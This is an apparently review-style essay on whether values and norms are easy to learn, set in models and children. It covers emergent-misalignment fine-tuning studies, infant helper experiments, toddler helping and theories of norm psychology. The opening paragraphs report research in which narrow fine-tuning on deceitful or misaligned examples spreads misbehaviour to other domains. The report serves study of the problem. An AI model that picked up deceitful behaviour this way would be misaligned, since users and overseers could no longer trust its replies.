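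The final loss measures how badly a model still predicts its training examples when training ends. It depends partly on how predictable the text is. If deceitful replies in a dataset all follow one template, a model will reach a low loss on them even if it has no leaning towards deceit. We can also infer little from a low loss about what else the model has learned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule, looking for models that fitted narrow bad examples equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong cases.

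The last is spread, meaning how far a lesson carries into situations the examples did not cover. For values this is probably the most important of the four, since no dataset covers every situation that calls for honesty. Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity on particular test questions before narrow fine-tuning, and could predict from it how well the model would behave on those questions afterward. This worked for both the pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions, which suggests that the pattern of spread is partly in place before fine-tuning begins.

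*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports a more controlled test in an artificial world of 8 domains and 12 tasks. The researchers varied how much of a "misaligned" variant the pretraining data contained, then briefly fine-tuned the model on that variant for one task in one domain. For a hard task, more exposure in pretraining made the misaligned behaviour spread more to other domains, where its strength rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 of its strength in the trained domain. For an easy task, exposure made almost no difference, so an experimenter who counted only examples could miss the effect.

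### Representations that make values cheap to learn

*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) was the first to test, on pictures, whether human-like representations help a learner.

One study compared 491 computer-vision models with more than 425,000 human judgments of image similarity. The models whose judgments best matched people's were far better than the rest at learning new categories from a few examples. Models with a very poor match also did better than those in the middle, as the study's theory had predicted. Under that theory, a student who reliably gets a teacher's comparisons backwards can learn to reverse them, but one who agrees half the time gets no information. Human-like representations can therefore help a model learn quickly, but a model can also learn quickly without them.

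Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, extended the idea from pictures to values. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or asking a police officer for directions. People rated each action from 0 to 100 for morality, honesty, fairness and seven other qualities, and other people judged how similar the actions were. The learner was a simple algorithm that predicted an action's score from the scores of similar actions. The similarities it used came from one of 20 language models and stayed fixed throughout.

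At each of 1,000 steps, the algorithm chose among ten actions and received a score based on the human rating. It learned on 25 of the actions, and the researchers then tested it on the other 25 without further feedback. The closer a language model's similarities were to people's, the better the algorithm chose among the new actions, with correlations of 0.63 for morality, 0.41 for honesty and 0.35 for fairness. Human-like similarities gave no advantage on new actions for difficulty, perhaps because how difficult an action is varies so much from person to person.

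The results during learning were weaker. For honesty, the correlation with the average score was only 0.08. For morality, algorithms with more human-like similarities earned higher scores but chose slightly more actions rated below 50. Wynn and colleagues traced this to actions rated just below 50, and found that these algorithms chose far fewer very bad ones. The clearest evidence of faster learning comes from their simulations with artificial scores, where algorithms with better-matched similarities took fewer steps to learn the values. In those simulations, a sufficiently bad match was worse than ignoring similarity altogether.

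A control experiment shows how much the right representation can matter. The algorithm chose about 38 immoral actions in 1,000 steps when it used similarities taken directly from people, and about 594 when it used similarities based on the length of each description. When the researchers rewarded length instead of morality, the length-based version did better during learning. They also gradually blended each language model's similarities into the human ones, and performance improved for every model. This suggests that human-like similarities are linked to performance not just because better language models are more human-like.

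In an extension, nine chat models played the game, reading past actions and rewards as text. Most averaged less than one immoral choice, which left little room for differences, and the correlations shrank to 0.10 for reward and −0.16 for immoral actions. Wynn and colleagues also tried 28 base models, which had no chatbot training, but these did not answer, so the extension does not show how such models would play.

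None of this amounts to a bias towards good values, because the algorithm's prediction is a weighted sum of the scores it has been given, with weights that depend only on similarity. If every score were reversed around the midpoint, the predictions would reverse too, so an algorithm that quickly learns to avoid theft from people's ratings would learn to favour theft just as quickly from the opposite ratings. The experiments support the idea that pretraining can make moral distinctions easy to learn, but not that it makes some values easier to learn than others.

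### A bias installed by data

Earlier training can give a model a head start on a task without teaching it part of that task. Hu and colleagues trained language models on strings of brackets before training them on English, which they call pre-pretraining. In the most useful of these artificial languages, every opening bracket must have a matching closing one, but pairs may cross, as in ([{])}. The strings contain no words, so a model that has seen only brackets knows no English. But they share some structure with English, since in both an early item can require another to appear much later.

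The largest model, with a billion parameters, was first trained on about 30 million tokens of brackets. It then reached the same loss on English as a model trained on 1.63 billion tokens of English alone, using 1.10 billion tokens in total, or 33 per cent fewer. Each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of English. The model was also better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

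The content of the early data mattered. Smaller models first trained on random strings, or on a language that only copied sequences, ended up worse at English than models with no pre-pretraining. Strings that imitated the local statistics of the bracket language without obeying its rule helped less than the bracket language itself. Hu and colleagues had expected languages that transformers can learn reliably to help most, but the published abstract reports only modest support for that part of their hypothesis.

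They also looked for the bias inside the model. After the bracket stage, they identified the half of the attention heads (components that pass information between positions in the text) that mattered most for brackets. Once the model had learned English, they switched off the other half. The model handled English much better with the bracket heads than with a random half of the heads, so it was still using what it had learned from brackets.

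This is closer to prepared learning than most of what pretraining does for values, because the model starts the second stage predisposed to learn something it has not yet been trained on. But the bias comes from data, not from evolution or the network's design. It also has drawbacks, since more bracket training beyond a certain point made the models worse at English, and even the best amount lowered scores on some kinds of grammar.

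A comparable experiment on values would need early data that shares structure with a norm but never mentions it. Researchers could first train a model on games in which players do better by keeping agreements, described without words for promising or trust, and then test whether it needs fewer examples to learn to keep promises than to learn to break them.

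## Whether infants prefer helpful behaviour

The bracket strings made English easier to learn even though they contained no English. A child's bias towards norms could similarly be a readiness to learn whatever rules the people around it follow. But the bias could also favour particular behaviour, so that a child prefers helping to hindering before anyone has taught it to. The strongest form of the first premise is that this preference is inborn, and psychologists have looked for it in babies who cannot yet speak, including newborns.

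### The hill experiment

Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007), in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, showed 6- and 10-month-olds a puppet show whose characters were wooden shapes with eyes. One character, the climber, tried and failed to get up a steep hill. In some scenes a second character, the helper, then pushed it up from below, and in others a third, the hinderer, pushed it down from above. The scenes alternated until the baby's attention had dropped by a set amount, which psychologists call habituation and take as a sign that the baby has absorbed what it is seeing. The researchers then offered the baby the helper and the hinderer and noted which one it reached for.

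Fourteen of the sixteen 10-month-olds and all twelve of the 6-month-olds reached for the helper. They could have been drawn to the helper or put off by the hinderer, so the researchers also paired each with a neutral character. Infants preferred the helper to the neutral character and the neutral character to the hinderer, which suggests both were true. Hamlin and colleagues concluded that babies judge individuals by how they treat others, and that the early appearance of this ability supports the view that it is "a biological adaptation".

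A 6-month-old could have learned that helpful characters are good to have around, because it has spent half a year with people who feed it, carry it and hand it things. Its early age is therefore limited evidence that the preference is innate. Critics offered another explanation in 2012. The climber bounced when it reached the top of the hill, and they argued that babies simply liked whichever character they associated with the bouncing.

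### The replication in 37 laboratories

*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a repeat of the hill experiment in 37 laboratories on five continents, with a design registered in advance. The project, ManyBabies 4, was part of a collaboration in which many laboratories run the same infant experiment to a common plan. The laboratories tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, and the analysis included 567. The 44 per cent excluded were a large share of the sample, but leaving them out would distort the result only if they would have chosen differently from the rest.

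Some infants saw the usual story. Others saw the characters push an inanimate object up or down the hill, so there was nobody to help. If infants just like upward movement, they should prefer the character that pushes upward in both versions.

In the social version, 49.34 per cent of infants chose the helper. In the non-social version, 55.85 per cent chose the character that pushed the object up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance or from the other. About half of the 567 infants saw the social version, so its margin of error is roughly six percentage points either way. The study could therefore have missed a weak preference, but not one as strong as in the original experiment, where 26 of 28 infants chose the helper. Lucca and colleagues concluded that the effect is weaker than earlier estimates suggested, does not exist, or develops later.

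Lucca and colleagues withdrew one of their article's results in a *Correction* (2025). Infants who had habituated had seemed more likely to choose the helper or upward pusher than infants who had not (53.29 per cent against 49.21). A defender of the original finding could have used this result to argue that the preference might appear once babies have properly followed the story. But Lucca and colleagues had coded the non-social condition as 0 and the social condition as 1, so the number they read as the overall effect of habituation was only its effect in the non-social condition. When they recoded the conditions as −0.5 and 0.5, they no longer found an overall effect. The data do not firmly exclude one, since they are only 1.73 times as likely if habituation makes no difference as if it does. The article's main conclusions did not change.

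### Why it might have failed

The psychologist Michael Frank, who took part in the project, gave possible explanations for the result in *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024). The original finding and its successful replications may have been false positives or confounded. Or something about this version may have stopped babies from showing a preference they do have, for instance because the action was too fast. Testing a thousand babies reduces the influence of individual differences, but they all watched the same few films. Frank noted that the choice of method had considerably changed the size of the effect in the first ManyBabies project.

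Experts in the field worked together to design a version of the experiment that would bring out infants' preference for helpful behaviour, but they failed. Even if the preference exists, then, nobody knows how to produce it reliably. Hamlin worked on the project to the end, although it called some of her earlier results into question. A preference that depends on getting a film just right also seems unlikely to have much effect on a child in everyday life, unless real people bring it out more easily than films do.

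Infants have also shown the preference when watching video, which makes it less likely that the results differed because the 2007 experiment used live puppets and ManyBabies 4 used video. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) tested 24 infants at home over a video call. The infants watched a recorded show in which a bear dropped its ball and, in separate scenes, one rabbit rolled it back and another ran off with it. After four scenes with each rabbit, both appeared on screen and a voice asked "Who do you like?" Twenty-two of the 24 infants looked longer at the helpful rabbit, for about 10.1 seconds on average, compared with 6.6 for the other.

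This was a small preregistered success, but it used a different story from ManyBabies 4, measured looking instead of reaching, and tested slightly older infants. Woo and colleagues chose the ball story partly because earlier studies suggested that it produces a larger effect than another common story, in which a character struggles to open a box. The difference is also not simply between film and live shows. In an interview on *Episode 32* of the podcast It's Innate, Hamlin discussed her recent struggles to replicate classic findings in the laboratory, though not online.

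The preference was also fragile. In a second experiment, one rabbit behaved the same way four times and then did the opposite once, while the other never varied. Of 48 infants, 27 looked longer at the rabbit that had helped more. Woo and colleagues still found a preference in the analysis they had planned in advance, but the more helpful rabbit's share of looking time, 54 per cent, did not differ reliably from half. In a third experiment, where the inconsistent act came first, they found no preference. Everyone in a baby's life is unhelpful some of the time, so if one lapse in five is enough to confuse an 11-month-old, the preference can't be much use yet for working out whom to learn from.

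### What the pooled studies add

Averages over many studies still support a preference for helpful characters. Margoni and Surian (2018), in *Infants' Evaluation of Prosocial and Antisocial Agents*, estimated that about two infants in three choose the prosocial character, though there were signs that studies with null results were less likely to be published (publication bias). After the failed replication, *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited* updated that estimate with 181 results from 4,036 children aged up to 32 months. The new estimate was 64 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 61 to 68), and a check found no publication bias.

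But larger studies found smaller effects. This could be because small studies are more likely to become known when they happen to work, which a test for publication bias can miss. It could also be because the small studies used live puppets handled by experienced puppeteers, and the effect did differ between live shows and films. The average also combines helping with comforting and fair sharing, so it could stay above a half even if the hill show had no effect. The one large study with a fixed plan deserves more weight than the average on the hill show itself. The average is still some evidence that infants favour prosocial characters more broadly, though its narrow interval makes it look more certain than it is.

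### Newborns

The youngest babies are the best test of whether the preference is innate in Samuels's sense, because they have had the least time to learn it. In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025) showed five-day-olds pairs of looping videos side by side. One experiment paired approach with avoidance, and two others paired helping with hindering. In all three, the newborns looked longer at the prosocial scene, but only when the videos showed a social interaction. Hamlin, who co-led the study, pointed out in the university's announcement, *Kindness counts*, that these babies have almost no experience of the social world.

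The study's weak point is the non-social videos, which are needed to distinguish an interest in helping from an interest in certain kinds of movement. BPS Research Digest's *Newborns may have innate sense of prosocial behaviour* (2025) notes that newborns who saw these videos spent less time looking overall, perhaps because less was happening. They may have shown no preference because they were bored. Looking longer at a scene also doesn't necessarily mean approving of it.

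The result is also hard to reconcile with ManyBabies 4. A preference that was present at five days, absent at eight months and back at eleven would be very strange. More plausibly, at least one of the methods does not measure what it is meant to measure.

Even if infants reliably prefer helpers, they might not be judging whether the helper is good. According to *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (2026), babies may treat help as a clue to who cares about whom, so a baby could think the helper is close to the climber without thinking the helper is nice. But Woo and colleagues point to several studies in which infants expected a character to treat someone new the same way, which looks more like a judgment about the character than about a relationship.

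Studies of other animals have not settled the question. *Tonkean macaques do not prefer the helper or the hinderer* (2025) found no preference when monkeys watched the hill show. In earlier experiments, chimpanzees, orangutans and horses preferred a generous person to a selfish one, cats did not, and results for dogs were mixed. Since hundreds of human babies have also shown no preference in the hill show, the macaques' result may have more to do with the show than with macaques.

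### Toddlers who help

There is better evidence that infants help others than that they prefer helpful behaviour when they watch it. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) gave 24 infants aged 18 months chances to help a man they had just met. In one task he dropped a marker and could not reach it, and in another he bumped into the closed doors of a cabinet with his arms full of magazines. Each of the ten tasks had a control in which much the same thing happened but he had no problem. In the control for the marker task, he threw the marker down on purpose. Every infant did five tasks with the problem and five without, so for each task, twelve infants who saw the problem were compared with twelve who did not.

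In six of the ten tasks, infants did the helpful thing significantly more often when the man needed help than when he didn't. This rules out the idea that they just like handing things over or opening doors. Twenty-two of the 24 infants helped at least once, which is a low bar. It is more impressive that they took only 5.2 seconds on average, and that 84 per cent of the helpful acts came in the first ten seconds, before the man had looked at the child or mentioned his problem. He never asked for help, and he never rewarded or praised it.

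Three young chimpanzees also took part, with a caretaker they knew well. Out of 13 occasions each, they fetched an object 5, 10 and 9 times when she was reaching for it, and 0, 3 and 0 times when she was not. They did not reliably help with the cabinet or the other harder problems. Warneken and Tomasello suspected that the chimpanzees were willing to help but could not work out what the person needed. They inferred that the common ancestor of chimpanzees and humans already had some tendency to help. But people had raised all three chimpanzees and had rewarded them for handing over objects they were already holding, though not for fetching objects.

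#### Inborn or encouraged

The children may also have learned to help. Warneken and Tomasello argued that 18-month-olds are too young to have had much verbal encouragement, and that many of the tasks would have been new to them. But a child can learn from a smile or a thank-you long before it can understand an explanation of why helping is good. What it learns from passing a spoon may also carry over to a new task, such as handing back a dropped marker.

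*Early social-cognitive development as a dynamic developmental system* (2024) argues that children have abilities and motives that make helping possible, but that whether and how they help depends on their interactions with caregivers. The evidence includes links between how caregivers encourage and praise children early in the second year and how those children help, both then and later. Children who help more also get thanked more, which may explain some of these links.

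Warneken and Tomasello tested one form of encouragement in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*. Children who had received a material reward for helping were afterwards less likely to help than children who had received praise or nothing. If they had been helping to get something in return, rewards should not have made them help less. So the motive seems to be intrinsic, meaning that children help because they want to. But an intrinsic motive need not be innate. Many adults play the piano for its own sake because somebody once made them practise. Praise did not reduce helping as material rewards did, so the experiment does not rule out that children learn to want to help through praise, the kind of encouragement that caregivers mostly give.

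### How much of the preference is left

*When revealed after the fact, selfish intentions undermine prosocial actions in 5-year-olds* (2026) summarises the now common position that infants' preference for helpful behaviour may be weaker or emerge later than researchers first thought, but that toddlers clearly behave prosocially and need less and less prompting over the second year.

The finding that toddlers help willingly is about as secure as any in this field. Their motive to help seems more likely than not to be at least partly innate, rather than learned entirely from their parents, because they help quickly and in varied situations. But nobody can test this the way Cook and Mineka tested fear of snakes, because by 18 months every child has received help thousands of times. A tendency to help could therefore be universal and still learned, like the belief that water is wet.

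An inborn preference for helpful characters seems less likely now than it did in 2007. Most of the positive results come from small samples, and the largest test found no preference. Of the studies described here, only the newborn study makes learning an unlikely explanation. We would therefore learn more from repeating it in many laboratories than from another hill experiment with 10-month-olds, who could have learned the preference.

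The first premise does not require a prosocial preference, because a readiness to learn rules of any kind would be enough. However, that readiness would give no reason to expect the rules to be kind.

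## How children pick up the rules around them

On the weaker and more widely held form of the first premise, children are born ready to notice rules, work out what they are and care whether people follow them, but they learn the rules themselves from their community. The Semai of the Malaysian rain forest forbid both hitting and insults. The Yanomamö of South America allow men to settle quarrels by violence and value displays of fighting spirit. A baby born to one of these peoples and raised by the other would presumably adopt the rules of the people who raised it, since almost everyone acquires the norms of the group around them, whatever their ancestry.

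In *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, the philosophers Sripada and Stich (2012) use this contrast to introduce an influential account of how such learning might work. Psychologists call the mental mechanisms for learning, following and enforcing norms "norm psychology", and researchers disagree about how much of it is inborn.

### Two mechanisms

Sripada and Stich propose that people are born with two linked mechanisms. The acquisition mechanism detects signs of a norm in other people's behaviour, infers what the norm requires, and passes this to the implementation mechanism. The implementation mechanism stores the norm, detects violations, and motivates people to comply and to punish those who don't. In the daxing game, the acquisition mechanism would register that the experimenter called one move daxing and the other a mistake, and infer that players must use the bat. The implementation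 mechanism would then make the child want to play that way and to correct Max. Acquisition starts early in life and runs automatically, though it may fade after adolescence.

Both motives are supposed to be intrinsic, meaning that people value following norms and punishing violators for their own sake. The best evidence comes from adults. In an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, 240 people played an investment game in groups of four. Each player got 20 units of money per round to keep or invest in a shared project, which paid every member 0.4 units for each unit invested. If all four invested everything, each ended up with 32, but a player who kept the 20 while the others invested everything ended up with 44. Players could then pay one unit to take three from somebody else. Everyone was anonymous and the groups changed after every round, so punishing a freeloader only benefited strangers.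 Still, 84.3 per cent of the players punished at least once in six rounds, and 34.3 per cent did so five times or more.

This shows that many adults will pay to punish, but not that they were born willing to. It may not even show that punishment is central to how people enforce norms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), people who record their reactions to everyday violations rarely report confronting the offender, and instead gossip about them or avoid them. Willingness to punish in these games also varies considerably between cultures.

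Sripada and Stich argue that the mechanisms are innate partly because every known society has norms, including isolated ones. But every society also has fire and clothing, which aren't innate. Their better argument is that adults tell children what not to do but seldom tell them to get angry at others who do it, and children get angry anyway. A sceptic can answer that children could learn this from seeing adults get angry at rule-breakers.

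Even if both mechanisms are innate, they would do little to determine which rules a child learns. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used a mathematical model in 1992 to show that punishment can sustain any behaviour in a group, including a harmful one. Most societies do restrict killing and assault, and most encourage sharing and helping in at least some circumstances. But this could be because people are inclined to care about each other, or because groups without such rules fall apart, and neither explanation depends on a bias in how children learn norms.

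### What three-year-olds object to

The daxing experiment is the usual evidence that young children enforce norms. In it, Rakoczy and colleagues tested 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds from urban German daycare centres. Each child did two tasks in which a puppet's action was a mistake and two in which the same action was not. The three-year-olds used explicitly normative words to protest in about half of the mistake tasks. The two-year-olds also objected more when the action was a mistake, but mostly with commands such as "Take the stick!", which might only express what the child wanted.

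In a second study, 24 more three-year-olds each learned a game played with building blocks. Max then always built with the blocks in the ordinary way, but beforehand he said either that he was going to dax too or that he would rather build. Children protested far more when he had said he would dax, so they weren't objecting to building itself. They seemed to understand that the rules of a game bind only the people playing it.

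However, when Max makes a mistake, he also says one thing and does another, so children could be objecting to either. Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015) separated the two in *Young children's protest*, using a toy street and a traffic light. Thirty-seven children aged three to five watched a small figure announce that it would cross the road. In one version it crossed on red. In another the light was green, but the figure turned round and walked across the yard instead, which broke no rule. Five children said something when the figure crossed on red, and only one of them said that it wasn't allowed. Fifteen spoke up when it failed to do what it had announced, six of them in normative terms.

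The children knew the traffic rule, since 97 per cent answered the questions about it correctly. They were also willing to interrupt a story. When Brandl and colleagues acted out daxing with miniature figures in the same way, 15 of 32 children protested in normative words, about as often as in the original. Much of the protest in the daxing game may therefore be a reaction to the mismatch between Max's words and his actions. This fits the rival explanation in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* that children protest because something has surprised them.

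This mismatch can't explain everything, because several experiments didn't have it. Brandl and colleagues list them in their survey of the research, and identify one, on property, that also avoided the other confounds that worried them. In that experiment, by Federico Rossano and colleagues, an actor took an object or tried to throw it away. Two-year-olds protested when the object was their own. Three-year-olds also protested more when it belonged to a third person than when it belonged to the actor. When the object belonged to a third person, the child had nothing to lose and nobody had announced anything misleading, so this is better evidence of early norm enforcement than daxing, though it is quoted less often.

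Another objection, from *Developing an understanding of social norms and games*, is that the rules that define a game are not social norms, so experiments with games reveal little about how children come to understand norms. Someone who moves a rook diagonally has stopped playing chess, but has not wronged anybody. A child who tells Max "That's not daxing!" might likewise be correcting his use of the word.

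An experiment from 2012, also in the survey by Brandl and colleagues, partly answers this. Three-year-olds objected to moral violations whether the offender belonged to their own group or another, but enforced the rules of a game only on members of their own group. If they had been correcting mistakes in the game the way one corrects a misused word, they should have corrected outsiders too. They seem to have treated the game as something "we" do in a certain way, which is much closer to a social norm.

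### From what people do to what people should do

In the daxing game, the experimenter told the children which move was wrong. Outside experiments, children often have to work this out for themselves. In *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) showed children new actions without using words like "right" or "should". The researchers varied whether the adult seemed to be teaching and whether the adult treated the action as familiar. Even without a lesson, children inferred that there was a right way to do the action, mainly from signs that the adult was acting intentionally and that the action was well known to grown-ups.

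In a 2016 study by Marco Schmidt and colleagues, three-year-olds saw an adult do something once, spontaneously, with nothing in the adult's words or behaviour to suggest a rule. The children inferred a norm anyway, and objected when somebody else did it differently. The researchers called this "promiscuous normativity". In terms of Bayes' rule, such a child has a high prior that whatever an adult does on purpose is the way it should be done. One demonstration is therefore enough for the child to infer a rule, but the child will also see rules where there are none.

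Children and adults also tend to infer that what is common is correct. In studies in the United States and China, participants learned that members of a group usually behaved in a certain way, and then thought worse of a member who did not, even though nobody had said the behaviour was required.

Children also copy too much. When an adult shows them how to reach a goal, they tend to repeat every step, even the ones they can see are useless, and they criticise other children for leaving steps out. Chimpanzees shown the same kind of sequence skip the steps they recognise as unnecessary. Once chimpanzees and orangutans have found a way to solve a problem, they stick with it, whereas children often switch to whatever their peers are doing, even if it works less well. Researchers disagree about whether excessive copying is uniquely human. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it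 might be useful because, although each child wastes some effort, the group passes on its techniques and norms more faithfully than it would if everyone changed them.

Theorists of cultural evolution add that people tend to copy the majority and those with prestige. All of these tendencies would help a child absorb local rules quickly, whether the rules are kind or cruel.

The experiments do not show that these biases are inborn. A three-year-old has spent three years among adults who demonstrate the right way to hold a spoon, put on shoes and stroke the cat, and could have learned that adults' deliberate actions are usually worth treating as instructions. Comparing children with apes doesn't show whether the biases are inborn either, because ordinary apes have not had that upbringing.

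### Following rules that cost something

Children take much longer to follow local norms that require them to give something up, such as half of their sweets, than to pick up the rules of a game like daxing, which they can play properly without losing anything.

Sripada and Stich cite two cross-cultural projects. Joseph Henrich and colleagues had people in 15 small-scale societies play economic games that tested fairness and cooperation. Results differed a great deal between societies, and much of the difference between adults was already present by age nine. Richard Shweder and colleagues compared moral judgments in Hyde Park, Illinois, with those in Bhubaneswar, India, and found most of the differences in place by age seven.

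Bailey House and colleagues followed this up in 2020 with adults and children from eight societies. They found that adults' generosity depended on what other members of their society judged to be correct. In all eight societies, children became more responsive to a newly introduced norm at similar ages, in middle childhood (roughly the early school years). Their generosity began to differ from one society to another at about the same time.

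Children's behaviour drifts towards what local adults think is right, which we would not expect if generosity were mainly an inborn preference that needed only time to appear. The study suggests instead that children share something like a readiness to follow norms, which leads them to behave differently in different places. This fits well with Sripada and Stich's picture of a shared mechanism with local content.

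However, children who object at three when someone takes a stranger's property may not share as the adults around them do until they are seven or nine. In between, they get a lot of ordinary teaching, praise and scolding. We may therefore need to assume a strong bias to explain how quickly children learn the rules, but a weaker one to explain how they come to follow them when that means giving something up. The similar timetable across societies is some evidence of a shared maturing ability. But children everywhere also gain self-control and practice with other people as they grow, which could produce the same timetable.

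### The argument from the poverty of the stimulus

Linguists who think grammar is partly innate argue that children master rules that their evidence was too thin to teach them. They call this the poverty of the stimulus. The philosopher Susan Dwyer made a similar argument about morality, based on the difference between moral rules, such as the one against hitting, and conventional ones, such as not wearing pyjamas to school. People tend to judge moral violations more serious, to explain them by the harm they do, and to say that they would be wrong even if someone in authority allowed them. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

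1. Children begin to treat moral and conventional violations differently between the ages of two and three.
2. Nobody explains the distinction to them. Parents penalise violations of both kinds, and parenting styles differ widely around the world.
3. General-purpose learning could not find the distinction in such evidence.
4. Children must therefore bring an innate moral capacity to the task.

Jesse Prinz, in *Is Morality Innate?*, thinks moral nativists, who hold that people have an innate capacity specific to morality, ought to make this kind of argument, but he thinks it fails. Parents penalise both kinds of violation, but they tend to respond to moral violations with force and appeals to rights, and to conventional ones with reasoning and appeals to social order. Researchers have observed such differences among the parents of three-year-olds, and have found different styles of discipline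 in Japan and India as well. Other children also react differently, laughing at a child who comes to school in pyjamas but becoming furious with one who starts fights. Children therefore have more evidence than premise 2 suggests, and could learn the distinction by imitating how others react.

Dwyer might reply that children must also generalise, since no child learns from experience that embezzlement or murder with an axe is wrong. Prinz answers that adults tell children not to hurt people, and that this rule covers new cases. He predicts that children will be bad at guessing what adults think where no simple rule exists, as with sexual morality or the etiquette of rank. He challenges nativists to find a moral inference that children reliably make without enough instruction, and knows of none.

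The ideal test would be a child who had received no moral teaching. The closest case Prinz discusses is Victor, a boy of about twelve who came out of a French forest in 1799 after apparently growing up alone. His teacher, the physician Jean-Marc-Gaspard Itard, tested his sense of justice by dragging him towards a punishment closet after Victor had done his lessons well. Victor, who usually submitted to punishment, fought back and bit him. Itard took this as proof that the boy could feel injustice. But Itard had already spent a long time punishing Victor for stealing, and even rats can react violently when punishment replaces an expected reward.

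Prinz thinks morality is a by-product of abilities that serve other purposes. Caregivers can teach children to associate misdeeds with fear, sadness and shame. People can have feelings about their feelings, such as guilt at not being sorry. They can also imagine themselves in a victim's place and get angry on the victim's behalf. Communities can turn some non-moral habits, such as returning favours, into duties. Since every group needs rules to hold together, these abilities and habits would produce morality everywhere without an innate moral faculty. Prinz compares morality to religion, which is also found everywhere but which most researchers regard as a by-product of other capacities.

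Prinz's main point against Dwyer, that her evidence doesn't rule out learning, is convincing. His account of how children learn is less so. The direct observations concern parents of three-year-olds, but children supposedly draw the distinction earlier, so Prinz has to presume that their parents were already disciplining them differently. Empathy with victims also can't explain why three-year-olds correct Max, who hurts nobody by tipping a board.

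That last problem matters because Prinz argues about morality, while Sripada and Stich argue about norms of every kind, including rules about food and funerals. Someone could accept all of Prinz's arguments against an innate moral sense and still think that children have an innate readiness to learn norms.

### Learning a rule from examples

Prinz says little about how a child gets from a few scoldings to the right rule. The philosopher Shaun Nichols has proposed that children do it by ordinary statistical reasoning. Suppose a child is learning a household rule about shoes on the sofa. The rule might forbid only putting them there, or it might forbid letting them be there, in which case the child must also remove shoes that somebody else has left. Philosophers call the first kind of rule act-based and the second consequence-based, and most everyday rules are act-based. It would be strange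 for parents to explain this distinction to a toddler, so learning it looks like a good case for the poverty of the stimulus.

Nichols's solution relies on what is missing from the evidence. Suppose there are ten ways of putting shoes on the sofa and ten ways of failing to remove them. If the child learns of violations at random, a given way of putting shoes there has a probability of 1/10 under the narrower rule and 1/20 under the wider one, so each such example doubles the odds in favour of the narrower rule. After three examples, a child who started with even odds should give the narrower rule a probability of 8/9, or about 0.89. Under the wider rule, the child would probably also have learned of someone getting into trouble for leaving shoes on the sofa.

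However, when Nichols and his colleagues taught people new rules by showing them violations, people inferred an act-based rule from a single example of someone deliberately causing the forbidden outcome. In the shoe example, one violation only moves the odds from even to two to one. So people seem to expect act-based rules before they see any evidence about the particular rule.

This expectation could be innate, but Alisabeth Ayars and Nichols argued in 2017 that people may have learned it from other rules. A person who has met hundreds of rules, nearly all of them act-based, can reasonably expect the next one to be act-based too. They called this kind of belief about rules in general an overhypothesis. To test the idea, they taught some participants three consequence-based rules and others three act-based ones, then gave everyone a new rule to work out. Those who had learned consequence-based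 rules were more likely to think the new rule was consequence-based. In another study, learning three such rules had a stronger effect than learning one.

The bias is therefore easy to shift, as we would expect if people learned it. But an innate bias can also give way to experience, as the flower bats' attraction to a sulphur smell does. To find out whether the bias is learned or innate, researchers would need to study very young children, or children who grew up with an unusual mix of rules.

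Still, a learner can acquire a bias about rules from earlier rules, and that bias can make later rules easier to learn. The bracket strings helped language models learn English in this way. Someone who learns norms quickly therefore need not have been born with such a bias.

In Nichols's account, the statistics help only a child who already treats a scolding as evidence of a general rule, and not merely as a sign that this adult is cross today. They also don't explain why the child obeys the rule once it has worked it out. Nichols treats the motive to follow norms as intrinsic, so his account competes mainly with the first of Sripada and Stich's mechanisms and is compatible with something like the second.

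### Whether norm psychology is itself learned

*Rethinking Norm Psychology*, by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, challenges both mechanisms. Heyes accepts that adults have mental processes specialised for norms, but thinks that children get them from their culture. People inherit some implicit processes, such as learning from reward and punishment, that help them conform and make others conform, but these do many jobs and exist in many species. The explicit processes, which people use to think and talk about what is allowed or required, are specific to norms. Children build them from general reasoning and their understanding of other minds, by interacting with people who already have them.

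She compares norm psychology to literacy. Nobody is born able to read, and learning takes years of effort, yet a practised reader can't look at a word without reading it. A skill can therefore be specialised and automatic without being innate. If norm psychology is like this, parents and teachers pass on the ability to think in terms of rules as well as the rules themselves. A learner with general abilities might then acquire a norm psychology from enough exposure to people discussing rules. This account is closer to a language model's situation than Sripada and Stich's is.

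Children's understanding of normative language at 18 months predicts how much they enforce norms at two and a half. Hearing and understanding talk about rules may build the ability to enforce them. But a child with a strong innate interest in norms might also learn words like "must" sooner, so the correlation is consistent with both explanations.

*Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company* (Heyes, 2022) responds to several researchers' commentaries on the article. One of them, the philosopher Kim Sterelny, doubted that people have a special way of thinking about norms. He suggested that they may just apply ordinary reasoning to a special subject, in which case there is no specialised skill for culture to build. Heyes conceded that this might be right. She cited evidence that people reason about permissions and obligations using learned rules specific to those subjects, but acknowledged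 that specialists still disagree and that most of the evidence comes from Western people doing a single reasoning task.

Joshua Knobe suggested that people may have a single representation of what is normal, which combines what usually happens with what ought to happen. This would explain why children go from seeing that something is common to thinking it is correct. Heyes welcomed the idea and placed such representations among the inherited processes that humans share with other animals. In her view, culture adds the ability to distinguish what usually happens from what ought to happen.

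Jonathan Birch also thinks that norms depend on a specialised skill, but he thinks people inherit it genetically and that it evolved for passing on difficult crafts such as toolmaking. He objected that Heyes says far too little about the feeling of obligation. She agreed, but did not want to build a science on a feeling that is hard to observe, especially in infants and animals.

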